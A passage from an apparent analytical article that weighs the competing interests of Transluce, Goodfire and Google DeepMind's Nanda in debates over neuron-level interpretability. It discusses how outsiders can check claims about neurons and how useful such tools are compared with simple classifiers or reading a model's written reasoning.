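The critics have interests too. Transluce also has an agreement with OpenAI, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce had published neuron tools before Goodfire's essay, so Huang had reason to want that work recognized. He also had reason to want neurons taken seriously, so his admission that they were insufficient is more credible.

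Nanda works for Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI and with Anthropic, one of Goodfire's backers. He had also led his team away from reverse-engineering less than a year earlier, a decision that would look worse if reverse-engineering became practical. None of this shows that Nanda was wrong, and he had explained his reasons in public long before Cammarata published his essay.

Despite all these interests, outsiders can check claims about neurons, because the Qwen and Llama models are open and anyone can repeat the tests. Claims about usefulness are harder to check. Goodfire has agreed to publish what it learns at OpenAI, and if its researchers caught a problem during training by reading neurons, that would be the best answer yet to Nanda. But outsiders would need to know whether a simple classifier, or someone reading the model's written reasoning, would have caught the same problem,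 and OpenAI's staff will be much better placed than anyone else to find out.
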